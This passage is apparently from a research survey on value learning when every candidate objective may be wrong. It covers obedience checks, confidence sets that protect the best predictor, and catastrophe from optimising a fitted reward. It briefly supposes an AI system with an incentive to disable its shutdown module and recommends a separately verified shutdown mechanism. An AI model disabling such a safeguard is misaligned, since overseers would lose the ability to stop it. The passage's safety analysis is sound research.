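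Carey uses the example to criticise a check that Milli and colleagues propose. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. An order nearly always passes unless no weights in the robot's pool could make the ordered action the best choice. If too many orders fail, the robot infers that features are missing and obeys from then on. In simulations, the check improved the robot's results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. The check cannot detect errors in how the robot classifies actions.

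When every candidate has been ruled out, the assistant should stop acting on its learned objectives, just as Tavory and Cohen's program abstains when no model survives. It then needs a safe default, such as obeying or shutting down. Carey argues that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all contain mistakes. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to disable it.

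### Protecting the best predictor

If every candidate is wrong, a learner could try to avoid ruling out the one closest to the truth, but ordinary likelihood-ratio tests do not guarantee this. In *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2023) consider two candidates, one predicting that an event happens 25% of the time and the other 75%. The true rate is very slightly above 50%, so the second candidate is closer. With a large sample, universal inference excludes it about a quarter of the time. This happens when both halves of the data favour the worse candidate, the second half by more than a fixed threshold. Each of these has about a 50% chance of happening.

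Their remedy tests whether one candidate fits worse than another, without assuming either is true. The required lead grows with the square root of the number of answers, because chance differences between two equally good candidates grow at that rate. With 100 answers in the second half of the data and α = 5%, the rival must lead by more than 16 answers, compared with only three in the ordinary test. The standard version relies on a large-sample approximation and on checking the data only once.

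The result also depends on how the analyst measures closeness. Suppose one candidate predicts that a person never chooses an option, another predicts that they choose it half the time, and they actually choose it once in a thousand times. The second candidate is closer by KL divergence, because the first gives zero probability to something that happens. Park and colleagues recommend more stable measures for such cases. With these measures, however, their method in general guarantees only that the set contains a candidate whose distance from the truth is within a fixed multiple of the smallest distance among the candidates.

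The sequential model confidence sets of Arnold and colleagues allow repeated checks. They protect the models with the lowest prediction error, and the guarantee doesn't require any model to be true. "Best" can have three meanings:

- A model can have the lowest expected error at every step. No model may meet this standard, in which case the guarantee protects nothing.
- A model can have the lowest average expected error up to every point in time. This allows for a forecaster that is ideal from Monday to Saturday and slightly worse than some others on Sundays.
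- A model can have the lowest average expected error up to now. Some model always meets this standard, but it may not be the same one later.

The third meaning suits people whose preferences change, because a model that has dropped out of the set can return. Arnold and colleagues simulated three forecasters. One got steadily worse, one improved and one stayed the same. Which forecaster was best changed twice in 800 steps, and the set contained the current best at every step in all 100 runs. They also compared nine methods of predicting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations. At about a third of the stations, some methods dropped out and later returned, often after an update to the underlying weather model.

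For a value learner, the models would be candidate objectives, and the error would measure how badly each predicts the person's answers. The best-predicting candidate is well defined even when every candidate is wrong, but it can differ from the person's actual objective. In the example of the healthy eater who usually picks sweet dishes, the best predictor is the objective "this person wants sweet food". A model confidence set would protect that candidate from exclusion and eventually exclude the correct one.

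Prediction error also weights questions by how often they come up, regardless of the stakes. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and 1% of the questions concern irreversible actions. Candidate X is wrong about all of these and right about everything else, so it matches 79.4% of people's answers. Candidate Y is right about irreversible actions but wrong about 5% of all questions, so it matches 77%. X predicts better, although Y may be much safer to act on.

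The designer can choose a different measure of error, such as one that gives irreversible actions 100 times the weight, which would put Y ahead. But the designer must then know which questions have high stakes before the assistant has learned what the person values. The extra weight also slows elimination when "best" refers to average error, because the method needs a limit on how much two models' errors can differ, and a wider limit requires smaller bets.

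Even the best predictor in the pool may be dangerous to optimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximize a fixed approximation to the true reward, such as one fitted to people's choices. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Answers to 100 two-option questions provide at most 100 bits, and only about 28 bits if the person answers wrongly one time in five. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities can achieve valuable results with the same imperfect objective.
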